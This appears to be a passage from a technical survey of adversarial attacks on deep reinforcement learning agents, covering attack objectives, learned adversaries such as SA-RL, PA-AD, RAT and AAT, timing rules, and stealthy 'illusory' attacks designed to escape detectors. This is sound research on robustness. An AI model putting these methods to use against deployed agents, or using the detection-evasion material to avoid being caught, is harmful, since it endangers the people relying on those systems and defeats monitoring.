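The engineer, the mechanic and the neighbour all wanted to crash the car. A thief might want it to park in a particular side street, and a rival taxi firm might only want it to be late. These aims call for different attacks, even if the adversaries have the same access and may make the same changes. Most research on adversaries' objectives concerns observation perturbations, so in the formulas below the adversary $\nu$ shows the victim a false state $\nu(s)$ from the permitted set $B(s)$.

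### Any changed action

The least demanding aim is to make the victim act differently from normal. If the victim chooses from a short list, the adversary can lower the probability of its top-ranked action. For robots with continuous actions, the maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues looks for the false state

$$\hat s = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat s)\big)$$

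Here $\mu(s)$ is the victim's average action in state $s$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much its actions vary. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to changes in parts of the action that normally vary little. Suppose a car's steering has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5. Shifting the steering by 0.1 adds 1 to the total, while shifting the acceleration by 0.1 adds only 0.04.

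A plain gradient search can't start from the true state, because the difference is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the search steps to get away from this point.

The attack greatly worsened a simulated humanoid's performance but barely affected a two-legged walker, whose return fell only from 4,620 to 4,469. Another attack with the same limit reduced the walker's return to 914. Evidently, changing the walker's actions a lot did not necessarily make it walk badly.

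*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong et al., 2017) gives an example from Pong. When the ball was close to the paddle, a small perturbation made the agent move down instead of up, and it missed. An earlier perturbation, when the ball was far away, did not reduce its reward. If two actions have the same Q-value, swapping one for the other does not change the expected return.

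### A chosen action

An adversary can also pick a particular action $a^\dagger$. For a victim that always takes its top-ranked action, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, write the objective as

$$\hat s = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(a^\dagger \mid \hat s) - \max_{a \neq a^\dagger} \pi(a \mid \hat s)\Big]$$

If the expression in brackets is positive, $a^\dagger$ ranks first and the victim takes it. With continuous actions, the adversary minimises the distance between the victim's action and $a^\dagger$.

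The formula leaves open which action to choose. Lin and colleagues used the one that the victim ranked last. Another natural choice is the action with the lowest Q-value. For a robot with infinitely many possible actions, the adversary can search directly for the false state that leads to the worst one:

$$\hat s = \arg\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} Q\big(s, \pi(\hat s)\big)$$

The formula evaluates the action in the true state $s$, where it takes effect. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier attack had used the false state $\hat s$ both to choose the action and to evaluate it, and that evaluating it in $s$ instead made the attack more successful.

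The attack also depends on a good estimate of $Q$. Many robots train with a critic that estimates only the value of states, and even a critic that rates actions may be unreliable. For the robust Sarsa attack, which reduced the walker's return to 914, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a new Q-function on the fixed victim's actions and rewards. They penalised the function for changing sharply when the action changed slightly, because such jumps would send the search in useless directions.

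### A chosen state

The thief who wants the car in a certain side street doesn't care which actions take it there. With a target state $s_g$ and $H$ steps to reach it, the objective is

$$\min_{\nu}\ \lVert s_{t+H} - s_g \rVert_2$$

Lin and colleagues call their method for this the enchanting attack. In their experiments, a state is a game image.

1. A network trained on recorded play predicts the image that would follow a given sequence of actions.
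2. The adversary samples 2,000 sequences of $H$ actions and keeps the 400 whose predicted final images are closest to the target. It then samples new sequences that resemble these, and after several rounds it adopts the best one.
3. It perturbs the current image to make the victim take the first action of that sequence.
4. When the next real image arrives, it makes a new plan, in case the victim did something else.

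The adversary needs the victim's network only for the third step. It can learn to predict the game without knowing anything about the victim.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. To get a target, they let the agent play up to some point, continued with random actions for $H$ steps, and recorded the resulting game state. They then attacked the agent from the point where the random actions had begun. When $H$ was below 40, the attack reached the target more than 70% of the time in three of the games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

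These targets were generated in a way that guaranteed the agent could reach them, but they were not necessarily harmful to it. The measure of success was also crude, since two images can be close in pixels even if the ball is in a different place. It would be useful to compare the 70% with how often an unattacked agent ends up close to the same target, especially over short horizons. Still, the attack showed that an adversary can plan a sequence of actions and then induce the victim to take them one at a time.

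### The lowest return

The most common objective in research is to minimise what the victim earns:

$$\nu^* = \arg\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}[G_0]$$

To see what such an adversary has to do, let $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ be the victim's values without an attack, and let $a_t$ be the action it takes under attack. By the definition of the Q-value,

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]$$

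The gap between the victim's value and the Q-value of the action taken is therefore

$$V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_t) - \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - r_t \mid s_t, a_t\big]$$

Now multiply each gap by $\gamma^t$ and add them up over the episode. The value of $s_{t+1}$ appears with a minus sign at one step and with a plus sign at the next, so all the values cancel except the first. The rewards add up to the return, which gives

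$$V^\pi(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}[G_0] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

By the performance difference lemma, the lost return equals the expected sum of the gaps along the attacked trajectory. This holds for attacks on observations or actions, which don't change how the environment responds to each action. The earlier formula for regret has the same form but uses optimal values instead of the victim's own. With the victim's values, a gap can be negative, because an attack may accidentally push a mediocre agent into a better action.

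The adversary can increase this sum by making the gap at the current step large or by leading the victim to states where large gaps are possible later. Suppose there is no discounting and a car would earn 10 on its normal route. At a fork, the adversary can make it take action b, a mountain road, or action c, a detour through a town.

| First action | Return if the adversary then stops | Return if it continues | Gap at the first step | Gap at the second step if it continues |
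|---|---|---|---|---|
| b (mountain road) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| c (town) | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

An adversary that minimises the immediate Q-value compares 9 for b with 7 for c and picks c, so the car ends up with 6. An adversary that plans compares 0 for b with 6 for c and picks b, so the car ends up with 0. The mountain road is almost as good as the normal route if nobody attacks the car, but it has a cliff that the adversary can make the car drive off. The victim's Q-function doesn't reflect this danger, because a Q-value is the expected return if the victim follows its normal policy afterwards.

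Sun and colleagues prove that an adversary can miss the most harmful attack if it uses either of two common shortcuts, making the best action less likely or making the worst action more likely. In one of their constructions, the most harmful attack makes the victim more likely to take its normal best action. Suppose a car continues along a motorway with probability 0.6 and otherwise stops at a rest area. Stopping is worth 6. Continuing later earns 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 8. The adversary can shift the first probability by 0.3 and the second by 0.4.

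With the second shift, the motorway is worth only 4, less than the rest area. If the adversary makes the normally better choice less likely, the car continues with probability 0.3 and earns 5.4 on average. If it makes that choice more likely, the car continues with probability 0.9 and earns only 4.2.

### Why the best attack is the solution of an MDP

The planning adversary needs values that already include its own future attacks. For a fixed victim policy $\pi$, Zhang and colleagues show that these satisfy

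$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

This has the same form as the equation for an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP, except that the adversary makes the decisions. Its action is the false state $\hat s$, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The next state follows from

$$\hat T(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

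A large penalty keeps the adversary from choosing false states outside $B(s)$. As with an adversarial opponent, the fixed victim becomes part of the adversary's environment, so the whole system is an MDP. The adversary can start from any guess at $\tilde V$ and apply the equation repeatedly to converge to the correct values.

Standard theory also guarantees that a single deterministic adversary is the most harmful in every state. If the victim kept learning during the attack, $\hat T$ would change over time and the argument would fail.

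*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* turns the result into a practical attack, which later papers call SA-RL. The adversary is a neural network that takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation. After the victim acts, the adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward. PPO trains the adversary like any other agent, without using the victim's gradients.

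The paper also uses a small grid to show that an agent can be vulnerable without a neural network. The agent follows an exactly computed table of actions, earns 1 at a target and loses 1 whenever it enters a trap. The adversary can shift the agent's perceived position by only one cell, yet it repeatedly sends the agent into a trap. A network that processed the observation perfectly wouldn't help, because the policy has no margin for error about the agent's position.

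The strongest earlier attack nearly stopped two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and the running HalfCheetah, but both still earned small positive returns. The learned adversary made them move backwards and earn negative returns.

### Choosing a direction and realising it

SA-RL has to output an entire perturbation at every step. For an Atari agent that means 28,224 numbers, and it is very hard to find a good plan by trial and error in such a large space. Sun and colleagues noticed that the perturbation matters only through its effect on the victim's action probabilities, and that an Atari agent has at most 18 actions.

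Their method, PA-AD, therefore divides the work between two components. A learned "director" decides how the victim's action probabilities should change, and an "actor" computes a perturbation that produces this change. The actor doesn't learn, and has nothing to do with the actor in an actor-critic agent. For a victim that always takes its top action, the director names an action and the actor carries out an ordinary targeted attack. For a victim that samples its actions, the director outputs a direction $d$, and the actor looks for the false state that maximises

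$$\lVert \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s) \rVert + \lambda \cos\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s),\ d\big)$$

The first term rewards a large change in the probabilities, and the second rewards a change in the direction the director chose. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.7, holds its speed with probability 0.2 and accelerates with probability 0.1. If the chosen direction is less braking and more acceleration, the actor might find an image that changes these probabilities to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

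The director doesn't need to set how far to push. If an adversary changes the action probabilities in only one state, and does so along a straight line, the victim's value only rises or only falls, so the most harmful point is at one end of the line. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that some optimal adversary always pushes as far as its limit allows, and that an optimal director and an exact actor together form an optimal adversary.

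In practice, the director is a deep reinforcement learning agent that may not find the optimum, and the actor takes a single FGSM step. PA-AD also requires access to the victim's network, whereas SA-RL can be used when the victim is a black box.

### The adversary's own reward

Harming the victim is sometimes only a means to an end. A rival taxi firm profits if the victim is late, but a crash that closes the road would also delay its own cars. McMahan and colleagues give the adversary a reward function $g$ of its own:

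$$\nu^* = \arg\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t g(s_t, a_t, r_t)\Big]$$

Different choices of $g$ cover the other objectives. McMahan and colleagues give the last two rows of this table, and the other rows follow the same pattern.

| What the adversary wants | Its reward $g$ at each step |
|---|---|
| Any changed action | 1 if the action differs from the victim's normal one |
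| A chosen action | 1 if the action is $a^\dagger$ |
| A chosen state | 1 if the state is $s_g$ |
| The lowest return | $-r_t$ |
| A copy of a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ | 1 if the action is $\pi^\dagger(s_t)$ |

The reward-based category of Standen and colleagues doesn't distinguish adversaries that maximize their own reward from those that minimize the victim's return. The difference matters most when the adversary's and victim's interests are only partly opposed, as in traffic.

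The fourth row needs a qualification because, in McMahan and colleagues' full model, the adversary may also falsify the reward that the victim receives, and $r_t$ is then the falsified reward. The adversary could score perfectly by reporting very low rewards, even if the victim drives as well as before. If the victim's policy is fixed and ignores rewards, $g$ should therefore use the true reward.

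The meta-MDP divides each time step into four stages, at which the adversary may alter the state, observation, action and reward. The meta-state records what has happened so far within the step. Since the adversary receives $g$ only at the fourth stage, each stage has a discount factor of $\gamma^{1/4}$, which gives a discount of $\gamma$ over the full step.

The polynomial bounds on planning and learning mentioned earlier depend on the size of the environment and of the victim's policy. The adversary must know the environment and the policy to plan, but to learn it only has to attack the same fixed policy over many episodes. Both results assume that rewards take finitely many values or that the adversary can't alter them.

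A polynomial number of meta-states can still be large. A fully visible grid of 100 cells with five actions and no reward attacks needs up to $100 + 100^2 + 5 \times 100^2 = 60{,}100$ meta-states for the first three stages alone. A single image of 84 by 84 pixels has $2^{7056}$ possible versions even if every pixel is either black or white.

A second theorem covers some large problems. If both the environment and the victim's policy are linear in a set of features, the meta-MDP is linear too, with at most one more dimension than the larger of the two. The complexity of solving it then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Deep networks generally don't meet this condition. The victim's problem is harder, because finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general if the adversary can alter observations.

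McMahan and colleagues computed optimal attacks on an agent that crosses a 10 by 10 grid with patches of lava. The adversary could act only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the agent scored 3. It scored −100 when the adversary altered its observations, −160 when it altered its actions, and 0 when it moved the agent directly. Moving the agent did the least damage, even though it looks like the most powerful attack, because the agent could see where it was and walked straight out of the lava.

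### A whole behaviour

An adversary may want the victim to carry out a whole behaviour, such as closing a window. This takes many different actions in many states, so neither a target action nor a target state fully describes it. An adversary with a policy $\pi^\dagger$ that already closes windows could make the victim imitate that policy, and Hussenot and colleagues (2019) attacked agents this way. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that a suitable target policy is hard to find, so they train one while preparing the attack, using judgements about which behaviour is better.

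A judge compares two short recordings, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks the one closer to what the adversary wants. A reward model $\hat r$ learns to predict these choices:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma^0)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma^0)} + e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}}$$

where $\hat r(\sigma)$ is the total estimated reward in a recording. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model expects the judge to prefer the first recording with probability 0.73. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains $\pi^\dagger$ to earn this reward. The adversary learns perturbations that make the victim act like $\pi^\dagger$, by minimising

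$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[h(s)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)) \,\big\Vert\, \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is 0 if the two distributions over actions are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight $h(s)$ represents how much each state matters, and a separate network learns it based on which weights make the adversary more effective.

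Bai and colleagues attacked simulated robot arms, each trained on one of eight tasks such as opening a drawer or locking a door. In one scenario, the adversary had to make the arm bring the object to within 5 centimetres of a different place. In the other, it had to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The judge was a program that made between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons per task, all of them correct. Human judges would make mistakes, and few adversaries would be willing to make 9,000 comparisons.

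On average, RAT succeeded in 85% of episodes in the first scenario and 91% in the second. Bai and colleagues also gave SA-RL the true reward for the target behaviour. SA-RL's average success rates were 63% and 24%, although it beat RAT at two tasks in the first scenario.

The low second figure is surprising, because an optimal adversary with the true reward should be very hard to beat. SA-RL evidently didn't find the optimum. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the states the attacked victim visits and those the desired behaviour passes through. An arm trained to open a window rarely starts to close it, so the adversary gets little reward to learn from. A target policy, by contrast, provides guidance in every state.

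Ablations of RAT support this explanation. Without the target policy, success on four of the tasks fell from 81–99% to 0–22%. Removing the weights $h(s)$ made much less difference, and on one task success rose from 84% to 90%. RAT also has an information advantage over SA-RL, because training the adversary by gradient descent on this objective requires differentiating through the victim's network.

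In a less formal test, Bai and colleagues attacked Decision Transformers, agents that choose actions with the type of network used in language models. They got a robot that had been trained to run forwards to run backwards, and a walking robot to balance on one foot.

### How strong the attacks are

The table below compares these attacks. The middle four columns show Sun and colleagues' measurements of the victim's return, where lower means a stronger attack. The last column shows how often Bai and colleagues' adversaries made an arm do the opposite of its task, averaged over the eight tasks. For that column, SA-RL and PA-AD received the true reward for the target behaviour.

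| Attack | Pong (DQN), $\epsilon = 0.0002$ | Road Runner (DQN), $\epsilon = 0.0005$ | Walker, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Ant, $\epsilon = 0.15$ | Arm does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 46,278 | 4,472 | 5,687 | – |
| Random noise | 21 | 44,725 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 1% |
| Best action less likely | −10 | 17,012 | – | – | – |
| Lowest Q-value | 14 | 5,765 | – | – | – |
| Maximal action difference | 15 | 36,074 | 2,869 | 1,759 | – |
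| Robust Sarsa | – | – | 1,336 | 268 | – |
| SA-RL | 20 | 43,615 | 1,086 | −872 | 24% |
| PA-AD | −21 | 0 | 804 | −2,580 | 23% |
| RAT | – | – | – | – | 91% |

Which simple attack worked better depended on the Atari game. Making the best action less likely worked well in Pong, while aiming for the lowest Q-value worked better in Road Runner. On the walker, the maximal action difference attack did little more harm than random noise.

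A theoretical guarantee is of little use if the adversary can't learn the solution, as SA-RL's results show. SA-RL was among the strongest attacks on robots, where the agent receives 17 inputs for the walker and 111 for the ant. On Atari images it did no better than noise, even though it trained for as many steps as PA-AD. PA-AD reduced the Pong agent to the lowest possible score with changes of a twentieth of a grey level, although storing the images in ordinary 8-bit form would round such changes away.

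SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD on the HalfCheetah robot, reducing its return to −660 compared with −356 under PA-AD, although Sun and colleagues say that PA-AD universally outperforms earlier attacks. A defence can also look strong against one of these attacks and weak against the other. An ant robot trained to withstand SA-RL earned 3,765 under that attack but only 220 under PA-AD. Conversely, a one-legged robot trained against PA-AD earned 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL.

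RAT has a high success rate, but other attacks often lower a victim's reward more. Bai and colleagues also attacked robot arms trained for robustness, covering four training methods and four tasks. They write that RAT can carry out stronger attacks on such agents, but it left the lowest reward in only five of the sixteen cases, while SA-RL or PA-AD did so in the other eleven.

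## When, how strongly and how visibly the adversary acts

SA-RL, PA-AD and RAT can alter every observation that the victim receives. But an adversary who wants a car to crash may need only one wrong steering command at the right moment. Waiting for that moment saves effort and may also make the attack harder to notice, although that depends on who is watching and what they know about how the environment behaves.

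### Tempo, magnitude and scope

In their survey, Standen and colleagues describe the extent of an attack by its tempo, magnitude and scope. Tempo decides at which time steps the adversary acts. Magnitude is the largest change it may make to any single number, and scope is the set of numbers it may change. In a simplified version of their definition, entry $j$ of the altered observation at time $t$ is

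$$x'_{t,j} = x_{t,j} + b_t\, m_{t,j}\, \delta_{t,j}, \qquad b_t, m_{t,j} \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad |\delta_{t,j}| \le \Delta$$

The switch $b_t$ represents the tempo, the mask $m_{t,j}$ the scope, and $\Delta$ the magnitude.

The FGSM attack by Huang and colleagues has a wide scope and a small magnitude, while a printed patch has a narrow scope and a large magnitude. Standen and colleagues expect a patch to do less harm than an attack of the same magnitude on the whole observation. The best patch can't do more harm than the best whole-image attack of that magnitude, because an adversary who may alter the whole image can choose to alter only the patch.

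In a team of agents, scope also covers which agents and messages the adversary alters. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues define tempo as the probability of attacking a given step and cap the Euclidean length of the change made to the messages. The survey's model of action attacks includes tempo and magnitude but not scope, although an adversary might well control a car's brakes and not its steering.

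A limit on each step and a limit on the whole episode lead to different attacks. In the earlier example, the agent accelerates instead of braking once every pixel shifts by more than 0.00425. If it faces the same choice 100 times and the adversary may shift the pixels by 0.005 at every step, the adversary can change all 100 actions. If the shifts may instead total at most 0.1 over the episode, splitting them evenly gives 0.001 per step and changes no actions, but concentrating them on 23 steps can change 23 actions.

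If the only limit is on the perturbation at each step, the best adversary has no reason to skip a step in advance, since it can always choose a perturbation of zero. Timing matters when something else is also limited, such as the total change in the look-ahead action attack of Lee and colleagues, or the number of attacked steps. Lin and colleagues require $\sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$, with $\Gamma$ much smaller than the length of the episode. An adversary that may attack five of 400 steps can choose them in about 83 billion ways, so it needs a rule for deciding when to attack.

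### Rules for choosing the moment

The return that an attack removes is the sum of the gaps between the victim's value and the Q-value of the action it takes (the value-gap identity). Suppose the adversary can induce the worst action at any step, and the gaps at five steps are 0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.1 and 2.5. Suppose also that there is no discounting and the victim meets the same states whatever the adversary does. Attacking every step removes 5.9. Attacking every second step removes 5.6 if the adversary starts at the first step, but only 0.3 if it starts at the second. Attacking only the two steps where the gap exceeds 1 removes 5.5, or 93% of the total.

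The assumption about states rarely holds. If the attack at the third step puts the car in a ditch, the adversary cannot attack at the fifth. An attack at an apparently harmless step might also lead to states with much larger gaps.

Attacking every step, as Huang and colleagues did, remains the usual baseline. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, treats this as the strongest setting because constant attack corrupts the agent's memory as well as its actions.

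In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song tested attacks at fixed intervals on an A3C agent playing Pong. With FGSM and $\epsilon = 0.001$, altering only every tenth frame had little effect. Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. An adversary with limited computing power can therefore act at every step without computing a new perturbation each time. Xiao and colleagues also reused perturbations, and their taxonomy puts such "online sequential" attacks in a separate category.

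Under Kos and Song's other rule, the adversary attacks only when the critic's estimate of the true state's value exceeds 1.4, which in Pong tends to mean that the agent is about to score. This attack used about 120 perturbations per episode and did far more damage than attacking every tenth frame, which used 125. But a state can have a high value without a large gap. For example, a car on an empty straight road just before its destination is in a high-value state, yet a slightly wrong action there may do no harm.

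The strategically-timed attack of Lin and colleagues comes closer to measuring the gap. The adversary attacks when the victim strongly prefers its best action to its worst:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s) \ge \beta$$

For a DQN, they first turn the Q-values into probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$, with $T = 1$ in their experiments. With two actions, $c$ equals $\tanh(g/2)$, where $g$ is the difference between the Q-values. The five gaps above then give preferences of 0.05, 0.10, 0.91, 0.05 and 0.85, so a threshold of $\beta = 0.5$ selects the same two steps as before. But the threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards were a hundred times smaller, every preference in this example would be below 0.02.

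At each selected step, Lin and colleagues stopped searching for a perturbation once no pixel changed by more than 0.007, or just under two grey levels. On average over five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. In most of the games, DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents.

For an actor-critic agent, $c$ measures confidence, which may have little to do with how bad a mistake would be. An agent may have learned to pass parked vans at exactly one distance, with a probability of 0.99, although several distances would do equally well. Lin and colleagues, however, assume that a well-trained agent is indifferent when its choice doesn't matter.

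### Looking ahead and learning when to strike

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that such thresholds consider only the current step. Their critical point attack simulates what would happen next:

1. The adversary trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. At each step, it uses the model and the victim's policy to predict the state $M$ steps ahead without an attack.
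3. It repeats the prediction for every sequence of $N$ wrong actions it could induce, letting the victim act normally for the remaining $M - N$ steps.
4. It attacks if some sequence changes a measure of danger $d$ by more than a threshold:

$$\big|\,d(s'_{t+M}) - d(s_{t+M})\,\big| > \kappa$$

Here $s'$ is the predicted state after the attack and $s$ the predicted state without it. In the TORCS driving simulator, the method measured danger by the car's distance from the middle of the road. The adversary could attack one step, tried 200 steering angles and looked three steps ahead. One wrong command was enough to make the car crash or lose control, and the method identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. The number of simulations grows quickly with the number of attacked steps, since two steps with 200 angles each would need 40,000.

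The absolute value in the formula is a weakness because an action that brings a badly placed car back to the middle of the road also changes the distance a lot. The rule could therefore classify a helpful correction as an attack.

Sun and colleagues compared this rule with the strategically-timed attack on another driving agent, which they trained with seven possible steering positions. The strategically-timed attack had to strike at about 80 of 400 steps to do as much damage as the critical point attack did in one. It tended to strike on straight sections, where the agent strongly preferred one action because it was earning a lot of reward. The critical point attack tended to strike near a corner, where the car was less stable.

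The critical point attack needed two steps in both Pong and Breakout, while the strategically-timed attack needed six in Pong and five in Breakout. These counts seem to refer to a single ball, because the six steps in Pong were 9% of the total, which implies a total of about 67 steps, far fewer than in a whole game. At two steps per ball, losing a game of Pong 21–0 would take about 42 attacked steps.

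The attack also requires a lot of preparation. Sun and colleagues trained their prediction models on about 20 million frames, and for the Atari games the models predicted the console's memory contents instead of the screen. The attacker also has to define danger separately for each task.

Their antagonist attack does not need that definition. A second agent observes the state and outputs a number $p$ and a wrong action $a'$. If $p$ exceeds 0.5 and the adversary has attacks left, it perturbs the observation to induce $a'$. The second agent's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it jointly learns when to attack and which action to induce. The attack needed to perturb three steps in Pong and Breakout. On simulated robots, perturbing between one step (the one-legged Hopper) and five (HalfCheetah) was enough to reduce the return significantly.

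The antagonist sees the state but not how many attacks it has left, although the best choice depends on both. Let $W_n(s)$ be the lowest return to which an adversary with $n$ attacks left can hold the victim. If it can induce any action, then for a victim with a deterministic policy

$$W_n(s) = \min\Big\{Q_n(s, \pi(s)),\ \min_a Q_{n-1}(s, a)\Big\}, \qquad Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma W_n(s') \mid s, a\big]$$

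where $W_0$ is the victim's ordinary value. The first term is the result of waiting and the second the result of attacking now. An adversary with one attack left should let a gap of 2.5 pass if it expects a gap of 3.0 soon, whereas a fixed threshold of 1 would make it strike at once.

| Rule | Condition for attacking | Steps attacked | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | None | All | At least half the return lost in many cases |
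| Fixed interval | Every tenth frame | 125 per episode in Pong | Little |
| Value | Estimated value above 1.4 | 120 per episode in Pong | Much more than with the fixed interval |
| Preference | $c(s) \ge \beta$ | 25% on average | Same as attacking every step |
| Simulated damage | Predicted change in danger above $\kappa$ | 1 in TORCS, 2 per ball in Pong | A crash or a missed ball |
| Learned | $p > 0.5$ | 1 to 5 | Return falls significantly |

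The experiments used different victims and ways of computing perturbations, so the last column doesn't rank the rules.

### Perturbations linked across time

All these rules decide when to attack, but not whether one perturbation should depend on the last. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* presents AAT, a method that links successive perturbations. AAT perturbs every step and limits the $L_2$ size of each perturbation, so its contribution concerns the content of the attack rather than its timing.

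AAT is a transformer that takes as input a record of recent states, the victim's actions and its own earlier perturbations. It processes this record over three windows, by default the last 5, 10 and 20 steps, and combines the results. The short window is meant to help it change the victim's next action, and the longer ones to keep successive perturbations working towards the same result.

AAT learns from recorded attacks. For each recorded perturbation, it estimates an advantage $A$, which measures how much more the perturbation achieves than is usual in that situation. It then shrinks extreme estimates:

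$$\tilde A = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 9 becomes 0.9. No estimate can exceed $1/\lambda$, so one overestimate can't dominate training. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match that advantage.

The Breakout results include TSGE, another attack that uses a learned policy. Lower scores mean stronger attacks. In the black-box columns, the adversary prepared its attack on a substitute agent.

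| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 426.6 | 355.8 | 426.6 |
| FGSM at every step | 34.3 | 40.6 | 118.3 | 130.3 |
| Strategically-timed | 57.7 | 44.4 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | 65.7 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| TSGE | 6.4 | 34.3 | 43.7 | 89.4 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 20.2 |

AAT was by far the strongest attack on the PPO agent. Against Pong agents with one of three defences, it gave the victim its lowest score in eight of twelve cases. In a football game, simpler attacks often made the victim lose control of the ball, while AAT tended to make it pass to an opponent. AAT is also fast, taking about two milliseconds per perturbation. Across all tests, AAT's advantage over earlier learned attacks was about 3% according to the paper, far less than the Breakout results suggest.

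It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the links across time. Three windows worked better than one, but even the single window covered five steps, so this compares a longer memory with a shorter one. In theory, the best attack on a fixed victim without memory depends only on the current state. A record of past perturbations can help if the victim remembers what it saw, or if the adversary hasn't learned the best attack.

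AAT also depends on having effective attacks to learn from. In Seaquest, it reduced a DQN's score from 2,385 to about 360 when it learned from attacks that had already removed more than 80% of the return, but only to 2,326 when it learned from random attacks.

The paper tested two detectors on 1,000 altered states from each attack and reports that AAT evaded them effectively. Both detectors examine each state on its own, so they have less information than a victim that remembers the previous observation.

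### Observations that contradict one another

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and reads its position ten times a second, so successive readings should be 2 metres apart. An adversary may shift each reading by up to half a metre. If it alternates between forward and backward shifts, the true positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 become 0.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Each reading is plausible on its own, but together they imply that the car travels at 10, then 30, then 10 metres per second. That requires an acceleration of about twenty times gravity, which no car can achieve.

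If the adversary shifts every reading forward by 3 metres, the distances between the shifted readings stay correct. This is a larger perturbation by any norm, but only the first shifted reading could conflict with what the car knows about how it moves.

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found a similar problem in attacks on agents that manage electricity use. With a tight enough limit on the perturbations, a statistical test could not distinguish the altered observations from the originals, but the attack also did less damage. The differences between successive observations might still have revealed the attack.

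### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit what a victim could detect instead of the size of the perturbation. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution that the victim experiences under the adversary $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack solves

$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}[G_0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

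Here $\epsilon$ limits a statistical difference and not a change in pixels. It also limits every possible detector. If a detector raises a false alarm in a share $\alpha$ of normal episodes and catches a share $p$ of attacked ones, then

$$\alpha \ln \frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha) \ln \frac{1-\alpha}{1-p} \le \epsilon$$

With a false alarm rate of $\alpha = 0.03$ and a divergence bound of $\epsilon = 0.1$ per episode, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked episodes. Over ten independent episodes, however, the divergence can add up to 1, and a detector with the same overall false alarm rate could then detect up to about 69% of attacks. The attack stays hidden however long the victim watches only if $\epsilon = 0$, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call a perfect illusory attack.

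Their simplest example lasts one step. The world is in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. Rewards of 2 for a correct choice in A, 0.5 for a correct choice in B and 0 for a mistake reproduce the paper's figures:

- Without an attack, the victim earns 1 on average.
- An ordinary adversary always shows the wrong state, and the victim earns nothing. But the victim now sees A two thirds of the time, which gives the attack away in the long run.
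- A perfect illusory adversary always shows B when the state is A, and tosses a coin when the state is B. The victim sees A exactly a third of the time, as it should, and earns 1/6.

The adversary pays for secrecy by letting the victim earn that 1/6.

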